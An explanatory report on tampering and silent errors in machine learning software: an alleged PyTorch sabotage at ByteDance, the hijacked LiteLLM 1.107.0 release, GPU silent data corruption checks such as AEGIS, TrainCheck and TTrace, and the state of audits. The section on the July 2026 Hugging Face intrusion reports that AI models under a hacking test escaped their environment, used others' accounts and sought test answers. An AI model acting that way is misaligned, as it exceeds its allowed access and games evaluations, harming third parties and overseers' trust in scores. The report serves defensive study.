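The most important claim for low-level software is that Tian altered PyTorch's source code on the cluster. It comes only from the colleagues' statement and press reports about it, such as 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). ByteDance's notice, as quoted in the press, mentions altered code but doesn't specify which code. The post on PyTorch's forum cited the case to illustrate the danger of malicious model files, which the notice doesn't mention either.

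The court's award doesn't show that the judges accepted the claims about PyTorch, because stopping a colleague's experiments could plausibly breach an internship contract by itself. The press reports don't explain which technical claims the court considered proved.

凤凰网 counted three colleagues who had signed the statement with their real names, while 虎嗅网 counted five. 凤凰网 looked up its three and found that two were joint first authors on the paper about Goku, a video generation project that the statement describes as the main target. This is good evidence that the statement comes from people who were there, but they were also the people whose work suffered, and nobody independent has published a check of their records. They also describe Goku as strategically important, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's assurance that official projects were unaffected, unless the company did not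 count Goku as one.

If their account is right, the interference lasted as long as it did because it looked like ordinary, random failure. Goku's training kept failing irregularly between May and July, and the team repeatedly read logs, restarted jobs and tried other machines. When only a few of many machines malfunction, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. A successful run after a change proves little, because the fault might not have occurred that time anyway. ByteDance's engineers had the same difficulty with the accidental embedding race.

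The colleagues say they found the cause by chance. On July 30, while looking into a failing job, a team member noticed strange changes in one machine's copy of PyTorch, including its data loader. According to the statement, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine. The team then questioned Tian and began an internal investigation.

A routine integrity check might have found such changes much sooner. Everyone who installs a given version of PyTorch gets the same files, so a program can hash the installed files and compare them with a clean copy. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the team ran such a check. Many research teams have a practical reason not to, since their members often edit installed libraries for legitimate purposes and each edit would set off an alarm.

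### LiteLLM 1.107.0

A hijacked release of a popular package can affect more people than tampering with one company's cluster would, because it can reach everyone who installs it. Users have little reason to suspect the release because it comes from the usual source.

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets programs send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. On October 21, 2026, its official release system built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which contained malware. Jensen and Wang (2026) give the maintainers' account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

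Almost five months earlier, on May 27, a file in one of the company's public repositories had exposed the master key to a system for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but they never canceled this one. On October 10, an unknown attacker used it to enter the system, which held a credential with an owner's powers over all the company's code on GitHub. The attacker then also stole two engineers' credentials. Eleven days later, the attacker made the release system take its source code from another repository and used the engineers' credentials to start and approve the release.

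Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier the same week to publish fixes more often. The rule might not have stopped the attack anyway. Jensen and Wang point out that somebody with an owner's powers could have removed the rule.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for the day of the release, in UTC:

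| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The package appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) appear |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The package was available for an hour and 44 minutes, and the last container images for just over two and a half hours. The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them. An outsider took 27 minutes to report the attack, but the company did not learn of it for most of another hour.

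LiteLLM then removed all but one member from its GitHub organization and began replacing all its credentials, whether or not it had evidence that they had been stolen. Earlier versions of the package and the private release for enterprise customers were safe.

### Why the signature was valid

This was LiteLLM's second such incident in a year. After an attack in March, described in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company built a new release system with isolated environments and stricter controls. It also added build provenance, a record that lets users verify that a release came from the company and nobody has changed it since.

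Both statements were true of version 1.107.0. The company's own system had built the package, and nobody altered it afterward. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, but a signature does not show whether the code came from the repository that LiteLLM's engineers had reviewed.

Comparing the package with the reviewed source code would have been a better test, since the attacker's code was not in that source. The comparison is easy only if building the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise, the person checking has to work out which differences are harmless, as engineers do when two correct kernels round differently. Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have avoided this one, but it delays security fixes.

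Two days after the attack, LiteLLM replaced the key it used to sign container images. In November, it stopped storing such a key and switched to "keyless" signing, the approach Sigstore offers to model publishers. This change alone would not have prevented the October release, because the compromised system would still have signed whatever it built.

### What the malware did

The malware in version 1.107.0 stole credentials and loaded tools for running further commands on the victim's computer. According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker mainly looked inside LiteLLM's own systems for keys that give access to paid AI models. This suggests that the attacker wanted things to use or sell.

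Nobody has reported that the malware changed a model, a training run or an evaluation score. That doesn't quite prove it didn't, because an attacker who can run commands on a machine can also change its files. A team that trained or tested models on an affected machine would have good reason to check its data and weights as well as replace its passwords.

LiteLLM is also in a sensitive position because it carries prompts to a model and the answers back. An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of how little users see of this layer. For six days, a change in how LiteLLM arranged certain messages stopped many requests from reusing earlier computation. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that reused earlier computation fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so the only signs were the lower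 reuse rate and the bill.

Other packages for working with language models have had hijacked releases. In May 2026, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them Mistral AI's library for using its models online. The malware ran as soon as a program imported the Mistral library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the library. Its developers told users that the danger was credential theft, as in LiteLLM's own incident.

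### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so an intruder who could change files there might affect many users at once. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that someone had broken into part of its production systems and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. The wording about the models is weaker. Checking millions of models that other people uploaded is a much larger job than comparing a limited number of the company's own packages with clean copies. Hugging Face did have a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which makes its conclusion more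 convincing than an absence of complaints would.

It had identified the attacker only as an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for solutions to the test.

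OpenAI says the models were pursuing a very narrow goal, and its statement describes no human decision to attack Hugging Face. The case is therefore more like Sakana's kernels than like sabotage, because in both cases an AI system found a way to score well without doing the task. Stolen solutions could make a test score meaningless even if nobody had altered the model's weights or the evaluation harness, so hashes and signatures on those files would not reveal the problem.

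Both companies' security teams noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face credits its detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company stopped the intrusion and had already begun to reconstruct what happened when OpenAI got in touch.

Hugging Face later published a longer reconstruction, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 23-page report. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company afterward corrected the stated length of the attack and its description of the datasets. It also replaced its stronger language about answer keys with a more cautious reference to apparent connections. Whether the models obtained real solutions is therefore less certain than OpenAI's first statement suggests.

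OpenAI's account is consistent with Hugging Face's on whether files were altered. In its statement and the updates through July 29, OpenAI describes models that obtained information and used other people's accounts, and mentions no change to a hosted model or dataset. OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

### Tampering that would bias a model

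In experiments, academic researchers have shown that someone who controls only the order of the training examples can damage or bias a model. Others have shown that an altered compiler can add hidden behavior to a model while compiling it. Proposed defenses include fixing and recording the order of the data so that others can check it, and verifying the origin of every tool used to build the program.

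No public case shows that anyone has done this to a real model by altering a kernel, compiler or numerical library. The allegation about PyTorch at ByteDance comes closest. If it is true, somebody altered a low-level library to damage training. The colleagues describe failed jobs and months of wasted work, but they do not claim that a finished model learned something the attacker had chosen. Tian disputes their account, and the appeal could still change the legal outcome.

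The lack of public cases is hard to interpret. Few people would gain anything from making a stranger's model slightly worse, whereas thieves can profit from stolen passwords immediately. Developers have also traced hundreds of silent errors to their causes, and the published accounts treat them as ordinary mistakes. Both points suggest that this kind of sabotage is rare.

Security companies look for malware that steals credentials, and one of their researchers reported the LiteLLM release within half an hour. A small change to a gradient calculation would be much harder for them to notice. Even accidental silent bugs in PyTorch often survive for years, and a developer who finds one usually tries to fix it without asking whether someone put it there on purpose.

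## Checks that run during training: faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours

A wrong gradient is easier to notice if the training software checks its arithmetic while it runs. ByteDance has run such checks on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs with a system called AEGIS, which looks for silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 35 million GPU-hours AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%.

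That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a 10,000-GPU job. *TrainSDC* reports that Google's Gemini team estimated one every one to two weeks. In Meta's training of Llama 3, silent data corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That percentage leaves out faults that let the job continue. At ByteDance, these were 15 of the 18 incidents, and they set off no alarm in the training framework. The other three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss.

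### Why earlier tests miss faulty GPUs

Data centers test GPUs before using them, but a GPU can pass and become faulty later. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Temperature readings and memory error counts looked normal throughout.

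The faults are also intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the operation 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors occurred only when the inputs were within certain ranges, so a standard test using inputs outside those ranges would have missed the fault.

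Another GPU failed a memory test, passed every test after a reboot, and corrupted data again a month later. In all 18 incidents, engineers eventually reproduced the fault on the same GPU, but the time between errors ranged from seconds to days.

Estimates vary widely on what share of faulty GPUs offline tests catch. Lei and colleagues attribute a figure of about 70% to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), but when they ran the manufacturer's tests on eight faulty machines, the tests caught only two. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools caught 30%. Lei and colleagues attribute their low result to strict screening that the eight machines had already passed, which had removed the GPUs with obvious faults. The 70% figure may therefore be reasonable for unscreened GPUs, but it is probably much too high for those already in a training cluster.

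If a job keeps failing, engineers can search for the faulty machine by replaying the job on parts of the cluster. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. Wan and colleagues first divide the machines into six groups of four neighbors and run a smaller version of the job on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by putting every sixth one together, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, which identifies it as the faulty machine.

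This takes two rounds of replay, however many machines there are. But someone first has to suspect a fault, the job has to stop, and the fault has to recur in both rounds. ByteDance's engineers needed replay for only 1.23% of failures, since simpler measures solved most of the others.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

AEGIS checks calculations that the job is already doing. For matrix multiplication it uses an old method based on a simple identity. If A and B are matrices, adding up each row of the product AB gives the same numbers as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by those sums:

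row sums of AB = A × (row sums of B)

For example, take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The two calculations agree. If a faulty GPU returns 58 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the check fails and shows which row contains the error.

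The check takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. For two N-by-N matrices, the sums and the extra multiplication take about 4N² operations. When N is 4,096, that is 67 million, or about 0.05% of the operations in the matrix multiplication. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move and store data for the check.

With whole numbers the two sides match exactly, but training usually uses bfloat16, whose rounding errors can hide a fault. Between 512 and 1,024, for example, bfloat16 can store only every fourth whole number, so rounding can change a result by up to 2. If a row has 4,096 numbers of this size, their rounding errors typically add up to about 74. An error of 8 in one number, like the one in the example, would be too small to distinguish from rounding, and a tolerance low enough to catch it would produce constant false alarms.

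AEGIS avoids this by computing its row sums before the GPU rounds the numbers to 16 bits. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running totals in 32 bits, and AEGIS adds up these totals. Lei and colleagues tested 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the check with artificial errors about as large as the normal 32-bit checksum difference. The 32-bit version caught 98% of them and the 16-bit version caught none. The 16-bit version needed errors roughly 10,000 times larger to do as well, and it never located a fault in production.

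AEGIS also uses an identity for attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens. The attention weights form a matrix P, and each of its rows adds up to 1. In the backward half of a training step, the GPU computes a gradient dV from another gradient dO:

dV = PᵀdO

Because the rows of P each add up to 1, each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. An error in the attention weights usually breaks this equality, so comparing the sums checks several steps of the calculation with little compute.

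### Confirming a suspicion

Even in 32 bits, the two sides of a checksum differ slightly, so AEGIS treats a large difference only as a reason to check further. It saves the row with the largest mismatch and the inputs needed to recompute it. Large models run in stages on different GPUs, and a GPU often has to wait for data from the previous stage. AEGIS uses this time to repeat the calculation, and it reports an incident only if the new result differs from the saved one by even one bit.

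During training, AEGIS raises the threshold for a closer look after a suspicious result, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again when no more appear. This keeps ordinary rounding from creating a long queue of calculations to repeat.

AEGIS found 12 of the 18 incidents without using a checksum. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results in the forward half of a step and recompute them in the backward half. The two sets of results should be identical, so AEGIS takes a short fingerprint of each, using the same exclusive-or operation as OpGuard, and compares the fingerprints. This method covers more kinds of operation than the checksums do, but it works only where the program already computes something twice.

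One of these mismatches came from a single bit that changed in a GPU's memory between the two halves of a step. The memory's error correction should have fixed the bit or raised an alarm but did neither. Lei and colleagues' case is good evidence that memory can sometimes be the source of corruption, although Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, write that it was not the source of the corruption they studied.

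These checks depend on repeatable arithmetic. If a healthy GPU could add the same numbers in a different order the second time, AEGIS would report rounding differences as faults. Making arithmetic repeatable can slow computation, as Thinking Machines found with its inference kernels, but Zheng and colleagues found that it changed the time per training step at ByteDance by less than 0.01%. They also report that repeatable arithmetic cut debugging time by 70%.

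### How good the results are

Lei and colleagues ran a training job ten times on each of the eight faulty machines. AEGIS detected all eight, although none of its methods did so alone. But the comparison with the manufacturer's tests is biased toward AEGIS, because the machines had passed earlier offline tests and engineers already knew that they corrupted data during training. A fairer comparison would use faulty GPUs that nobody had screened in advance.

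The deployment gives a better idea of what AEGIS misses. Engineers periodically replayed whole jobs and investigated unexplained crashes, and found one more faulty GPU, which had made an error in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs. Both findings suggest that AEGIS caught most of the faults, but the replays could also have missed a very rare error.

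AEGIS also issues a warning, which is less certain than a confirmed incident, when one GPU's checksum difference is far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work. It issued 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs that engineers confirmed were faulty, and six came from one GPU that they strongly suspected was faulty but could not prove. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when a model's numbers are unusual, and were probably false alarms.

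One alarm led engineers to a software bug. The training framework had read invalid input, which made a kernel write outside its memory. AEGIS detected the bug because it changed the result between the forward and backward calculations. AEGIS would miss a software bug that gives the same wrong answer both times.

The checks used 0.86% of the 35 million GPU-hours, or about 300,000, as much as a 10,000-GPU job uses in 30 hours. ByteDance kept the overhead low by running the checksums on only a sample of operations. In smaller tests, checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by 2.35% on average.

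This seems worthwhile if it saves a large job even a few days, but the benefit is hard to estimate. Lei and colleagues show one incident in which the loss and the gradients jumped, but do not report how much harm the 15 silent incidents did. Some may have done very little, like most of the faulty machines in Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that the effects of artificial faults can range from something like ordinary noise to lasting changes in the weights, and that recomputing the latest step after a suspected fault helps.

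### Comparing copies of a model

AEGIS tests whether a GPU correctly carried out the calculation it received. If the program specifies the wrong calculation, a healthy GPU will still carry it out correctly and the checksum will match. Finding these errors requires some knowledge of what the program is supposed to do.

Large jobs usually train several copies of a model on different examples and combine their gradients, so every copy receives the same update and the copies should stay identical. The developers of the Laguna language models check this by periodically hashing each copy's weights and comparing the hashes. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the check mainly catches defective GPUs but has also exposed race conditions and faults in communication between GPUs.

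The comparison can't reveal an error that enters a gradient before the copies combine their gradients, because every copy then receives the same wrong update. It would probably have missed the BLOOM bug too. The mismatched weights were on GPUs that shared a single copy of the model, so each complete copy could have contained the same mismatch.

### TrainCheck

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck after their survey of 88 silent errors. It learns more specific rules from healthy training programs, such as official examples:

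1. TrainCheck runs the healthy programs and records their function calls and hashes of their weights.
2. It proposes rules that fit one of five patterns. For example, two values must match, or one function must run before another.
3. It works out when each rule applies, and discards the rule if it can't find a clear condition.
4. During a new job, it records only what the remaining rules need and reports any violation.

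The third step matters because many useful rules hold only in special cases. When a healthy run splits a model across GPUs, most pairs of weights differ. In one of the researchers' recordings, only about one pair in 39 matched. The matching weights had the same name, were on different GPUs, and belonged to layers that the framework had copied instead of splitting. TrainCheck turned this pattern into the rule that the BLOOM run broke. A tool that kept only rules true of most pairs would have discarded it.

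Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration of the faulty code running. The BLOOM fault first occurred in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported it in the third instead of ten days later. Monitors for unusual loss or accuracy caught only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning.

One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early because the program miscalculated the number of steps. The other damaged the model only while the program was saving it. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers or temporary variables, so it had no record of either mistake.

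TrainCheck also helped explain six new bugs, mostly in DeepSpeed. Users had already reported the symptoms, but nobody knew the causes. This is good evidence that the rules help with diagnosis, but weaker evidence that TrainCheck would find bugs nobody has noticed.

False alarms are uncommon, but they can still take time to sort out because TrainCheck can learn thousands of rules. When it learned them from five or six similar programs, its false positive rate was below 2%. In one user's program it reported 100 violations, and 52 of them pointed to the real problem, an optimizer that was not updating the model. Jiang and colleagues could dismiss the others quickly because many concerned features that this model didn't have.

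The paper describes the slowdown as typically under 2%. With 100 rules, that was true of five of the nine test programs, while the other four slowed by 11% to 63%. The two that slowed the most were very small models, for which any extra work takes a large share of the running time.

TrainCheck can observe only Python code. It can't check operations inside a GPU kernel such as FlashAttention, and it interferes with torch.compile, so it can't check the compiled parts of a program. It also stores hashes instead of numbers, and hashes can't show whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error.

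### TTrace

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that programmers make fewer mistakes when a model runs on one GPU than when they split it across many. It runs one training iteration of the single-GPU and distributed versions with the same weights and data, then compares their intermediate results. The user has to describe how the distributed program splits the model so that TTrace can put the pieces back together.

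For each pair of results, TTrace calculates

relative difference = ‖reference − distributed‖ / ‖reference‖

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in X. Splitting a model changes the order of additions, so even a correct program gives a difference above zero.

To set how much difference to allow, TTrace runs the single-GPU version a second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. It bases the threshold at each point in the model on the effect of these changes there. This is better than using one threshold for the whole model, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

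The method would fail if rounding differences built up too quickly, since a correct program could then differ as much as a faulty one. The researchers' analysis indicates that in the forward half of a newly initialized transformer, the design behind most language models, the difference grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In tests with 128 layers, rounding differences stayed small, while the two bugs examined caused differences about 100 times larger.

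TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, an NVIDIA library that Megatron-LM uses. It also found three new bugs. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. In one of the new bugs, GPUs failed to synchronize certain normalization layers, the same kind of layer whose copies drifted apart in the BLOOM run.

One of the known bugs made the program look up the wrong rows of the embedding table. The loss took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of the correct run. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It can also give every part of the model fresh, matching inputs, which stops an early error from spreading and shows which part has the bug.

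Like torchtest2, TTrace runs before the real training job, so it can't detect a GPU that becomes faulty weeks later. The reference version also has to fit on one GPU, so testing a large model usually means testing a smaller version of it, which may not use the same kernels or settings. TTrace also did much worse on the production faults in Zhou and colleagues' tests than it did in its developers' tests.

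### What each check assumes

| System | When it runs | What it assumes is correct | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Throughout training | A healthy GPU gives identical results when it repeats a calculation | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |
| TrainCheck | Throughout training | The programs it learns from are healthy | 18 of 20 reproduced errors |
| TTrace | Before training | The single-GPU version is correct | 11 known bugs and 3 new ones |

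The assumption about healthy programs may be the hardest to verify. PyTorch's tutorial on custom datasets once contained the mistake with repeated random numbers, so even official examples can have silent errors. TrainCheck reduces this risk by learning from several programs, but these may share an error because programmers often copy code from the same tutorials. TTrace has a similar weakness if the single-GPU and distributed versions share a faulty function, because both will give the same wrong answer.

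The three systems could work well together, since a team could test its distributed program with TTrace and then run the other two during training. But their results can't simply be added up, because AEGIS's come from months of production, while TTrace and the third system were mostly tested on known, reproducible bugs.

All three teams designed and tested their systems to catch accidental faults. The faulty GPUs had hardware defects, and the software bugs were programmers' mistakes. Deliberate changes to code may set off the same alarms, but none of the three papers tests this, so a figure such as 18 out of 20 does not measure protection against tampering.

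## Who audits each layer today

Most outside reviewers of machine learning software look for security flaws, which let an attacker run code, steal data or crash a program. A wrong gradient does none of these things, so the people most likely to find it are the project's own maintainers, companies that train models with the code, and academic researchers.

Maintainers do most of the routine checking, reviewing changes and running automatic tests year-round. Employers or foundations fund some of this work, and the rest is unpaid. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts several of the best-known projects, including PyTorch, DeepSpeed, vLLM and safetensors, according to the Linux Foundation.

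### What PyTorch counts as a vulnerability

PyTorch's *Security Policy* in version 2.6.0 mostly covers what does not count as a security issue. An older copy, titled *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and had no such exclusions.

PyTorch's developers don't count it as a vulnerability when a stranger's model runs harmful code, because "Pytorch models are programs" and users should isolate the ones they don't trust. They also exclude harmful inputs to a model and the recovery of private data from its weights. Their broadest exclusion covers distributed training, in which GPUs working on the same job exchange data without encryption or any check on who is connecting, for the sake of speed. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code on the machines, and the developers expect users to protect the network themselves.

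A flaw in the restricted loader for model files does count, and PyTorch has published advisories for two of them.

The policy does not mention wrong numerical results, either as vulnerabilities or as exclusions. It refers researchers to a Meta page for the rules on rewards and what not to report. In practice, PyTorch's developers handle wrong results as ordinary bugs and take them seriously. In the study of torch.compile, silent wrong outputs made up almost a fifth of all high-priority issues.

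Whether a bug has a CVE matters mainly to users. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE catalogue and warn them about known flaws. If a bug that produces wrong results has no CVE, the scanner won't flag it, and a team that trained a model with the faulty version learns about it only by reading the release notes or the public bug list.

The policy also includes rules to protect releases from tampering. PyTorch builds each release from scratch on a temporary machine, without reusing files from its everyday test builds, which share a cache that an attacker might corrupt. Publishing takes an extra manual step because the necessary passwords are not stored with the code. Many regular contributors can write to the repository, but only administrators and an automatic merging program can change the main and release branches. These are sensible precautions against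 an attack like the one on LiteLLM, but the written policy is not evidence that anyone outside the project has checked them.

### Wrong results with CVE numbers

PyTorch's developers do not control which PyTorch faults receive CVEs, because other organizations can assign them too. VulDB, a vulnerability database, assigned one in March 2026 for a flaw in how PyTorch loads a type of model file. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 1.9 out of 10 and notes that the project had not yet responded.

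Some bugs that produce wrong results do get into the CVE catalogue. Several ordinary PyTorch bugs received CVEs on September 25, 2025. The list on stack.watch includes a function that computed distances incorrectly and another that shifted bits incorrectly.

A third bug from that day affected dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen values to zero. Compiled and uncompiled models could apply it differently, even with a setting that was supposed to make their random numbers match. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-202* (2025) rates the bug's severity at 5.3. The score reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, even though the bug changes the numbers and reveals no obvious secret. The scoring system was plainly not designed for arithmetic errors. The entry's text gives the fixed version as 3.7.0, but its list of affected releases gives 2.7.0.

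A clearer case for a CVE came from vLLM. It converted multichannel recordings to a single channel by taking a plain average, but an international standard gives the channels different weights, so the model received sound slightly different from what a person would hear. Most programmers would consider this design choice harmless, and it became a security matter only because of that difference. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34760* lists versions from 0.5.5 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected.

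These entries are too few and haphazard to show how often machine learning software gives wrong results. The catalogue isn't a reliable count of PyTorch's security flaws either. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) describes a crash whose "real existence" is "still doubted". Debian, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, lists that entry and several similar ones as open but has issued no security advisory for them.

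### Bug bounties and chip vendors

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws. Meta handles bounties for PyTorch, and specialized platforms such as huntr also accept reports about AI software.

People who report a flaw and the software's maintainers can disagree about whether it is a flaw at all, as happened with a huntr report on PyTorch's distributed features. UCSF's *Critical Vulnerability in PyTorch* warned the university's staff about it, but PyTorch had never intended these features for untrusted networks. The CVE was later rejected, and GitLab's advisory database now marks its entry as withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". According to the forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user updated PyTorch to clear the warning, but their company's scanner still displayed it, and there was no repaired version to install.

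Chip vendors have their own security teams, which matter more for low-level software because outsiders often can't read the code. NVIDIA's team handles reports about RAPIDS, the company's libraries for processing data on GPUs, and coordinates the repair and the public notice. Under the RAPIDS instructions, a report should include a reproducible example of how somebody could exploit the flaw. Someone who has found a rounding error or a wrong gradient usually can't provide one and would have to use the ordinary bug tracker. NVIDIA does fix bugs reported that way, including two of the three that TTrace found.

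### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face checks uploaded files for malware and suspicious pickle instructions, and has added scanners from security companies such as Protect AI and JFrog. This is the only layer where someone examines nearly everything the public uploads, and the platform and its partners pay for it.

The scans look for code that could harm the user's computer. They are not designed to find a wrong splitting pattern in a tokenizer file or an altered weight. They can also miss malware. ThreatRoundup reports that all five malicious GGUF models Düzgün found were still online on November 27, 2026. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from this, because they don't know how many malicious uploads the scanners caught.

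### Commissioned audits

Most open-source projects can't afford a professional audit. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit, finds the money, hires a security company and manages the work through repairs and publication. OSTIF says it published 24 audits in 2025 and worked with ten funding bodies. Its annual report lists $2.8 million in auditing and administration costs, or a little under $120,000 per published audit.

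The audit of ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices, came closest to the layers beneath a model. OSTIF hired Trail of Bits to do it, with support from Alpha-Omega, a program that funds open-source security. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) lists 42 problems, eight of them of high severity, found in nine person-weeks of work in January and February.

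Thirty-two of the problems came from failing to check data properly, mostly data in model files. The most common mistake was integer overflow. The software calculated a memory size without checking that the result fitted in its integer type, so a malicious file could make it write outside the intended memory. An overflow can also happen by accident, as it did in the vLLM kernel at AI21, so a security audit can find some silent errors, though that isn't its purpose.

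A fairly simple fuzzer found 23 of the 42 problems. The consultants also wrote rules to search the code for mistakes they had already seen, and found 26 more instances. Because they had found so many problems in so little time, they were "convinced" that more high-severity ones remained, and they advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the checks improved. ExecuTorch's maintainers worked with them on fixes, and OSTIF recommends updating to the latest release.

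The Trail of Bits consultants who audited ExecuTorch had time to look for dangerous patterns in its kernels but did not exhaustively audit them for correctness or memory safety. They concentrated on the program that runs finished models rather than the Python code that exports and compiles them. They also did not examine in depth the code for several makers' chips, including Qualcomm's and Samsung's. A developer who knew only that ExecuTorch had been audited could easily assume that somebody had checked its arithmetic.

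Other audits cover the sites that distribute software. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, paid for Trail of Bits' second audit of PyPI, about three years after the first (PyPI, 2026). The agency also paid for an audit of conda-forge, which distributes many numerical libraries. OSTIF (2026) lists seven vulnerabilities there, one of them critical. The agency's program with OSTIF invested $642,000 in all and produced 66 findings, and the projects fixed every one of medium severity or higher. These audits make it harder for an attacker to replace a package on its way to the user, but they do not test what the packages calculate.

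Some programs help maintainers improve their security without a full audit. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) covers 67 projects, including the numerical libraries SciPy and pandas. Alpha-Omega published a health check of how developers work on 25 open-source AI projects, including llama.cpp and Transformers. OSTIF's founder posted on vLLM's forum to offer the project a free review (Derek, in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*).

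Audits also go out of date. Cygan and colleagues examined one version of ExecuTorch, and its developers have kept changing the code since.

### Academic testing

Academic researchers are the main outsiders who look for wrong results as well as security flaws. They usually build a tool, run it for a limited time and report what it found.

*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for kernels that read or write the wrong part of a GPU's memory. Such errors often depend on an unusual combination of settings. Choosing settings at random is a poor way to find them because the framework rejects many combinations as invalid before the kernel starts.

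The researchers therefore wrote down the rules that valid settings must follow. For a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, the main rule is

output size = (input size + 2 × padding − spacing × (filter size − 1) − 1) / step + 1

For example, with an input size of 128, a filter size of 5, and padding, spacing and step all 1, the output size is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such rules for 13 kinds of operation. A program called a solver then found settings that satisfied the rules, excluding values it had already used to steer each search toward new combinations. GPU-Fuzz ran every test under NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer.

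It found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Five, all in PyTorch, were silent memory corruption bugs. Four wrote to the wrong place in memory and one read from the wrong place, and none produced an error message unless Compute Sanitizer was running. The developers had confirmed 11 of the 13 bugs and fixed another, and the last had only been reported.

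The GPU-Fuzz paper doesn't show that any of the five bugs changed a real model's output. The researchers also tested PyTorch 2.3.1, which was already old. GPU-Fuzz depends on Compute Sanitizer, so it can't find races in the part of NVIDIA's hardware that Compute Sanitizer didn't yet cover, or kernels that use the right memory but the wrong formula.

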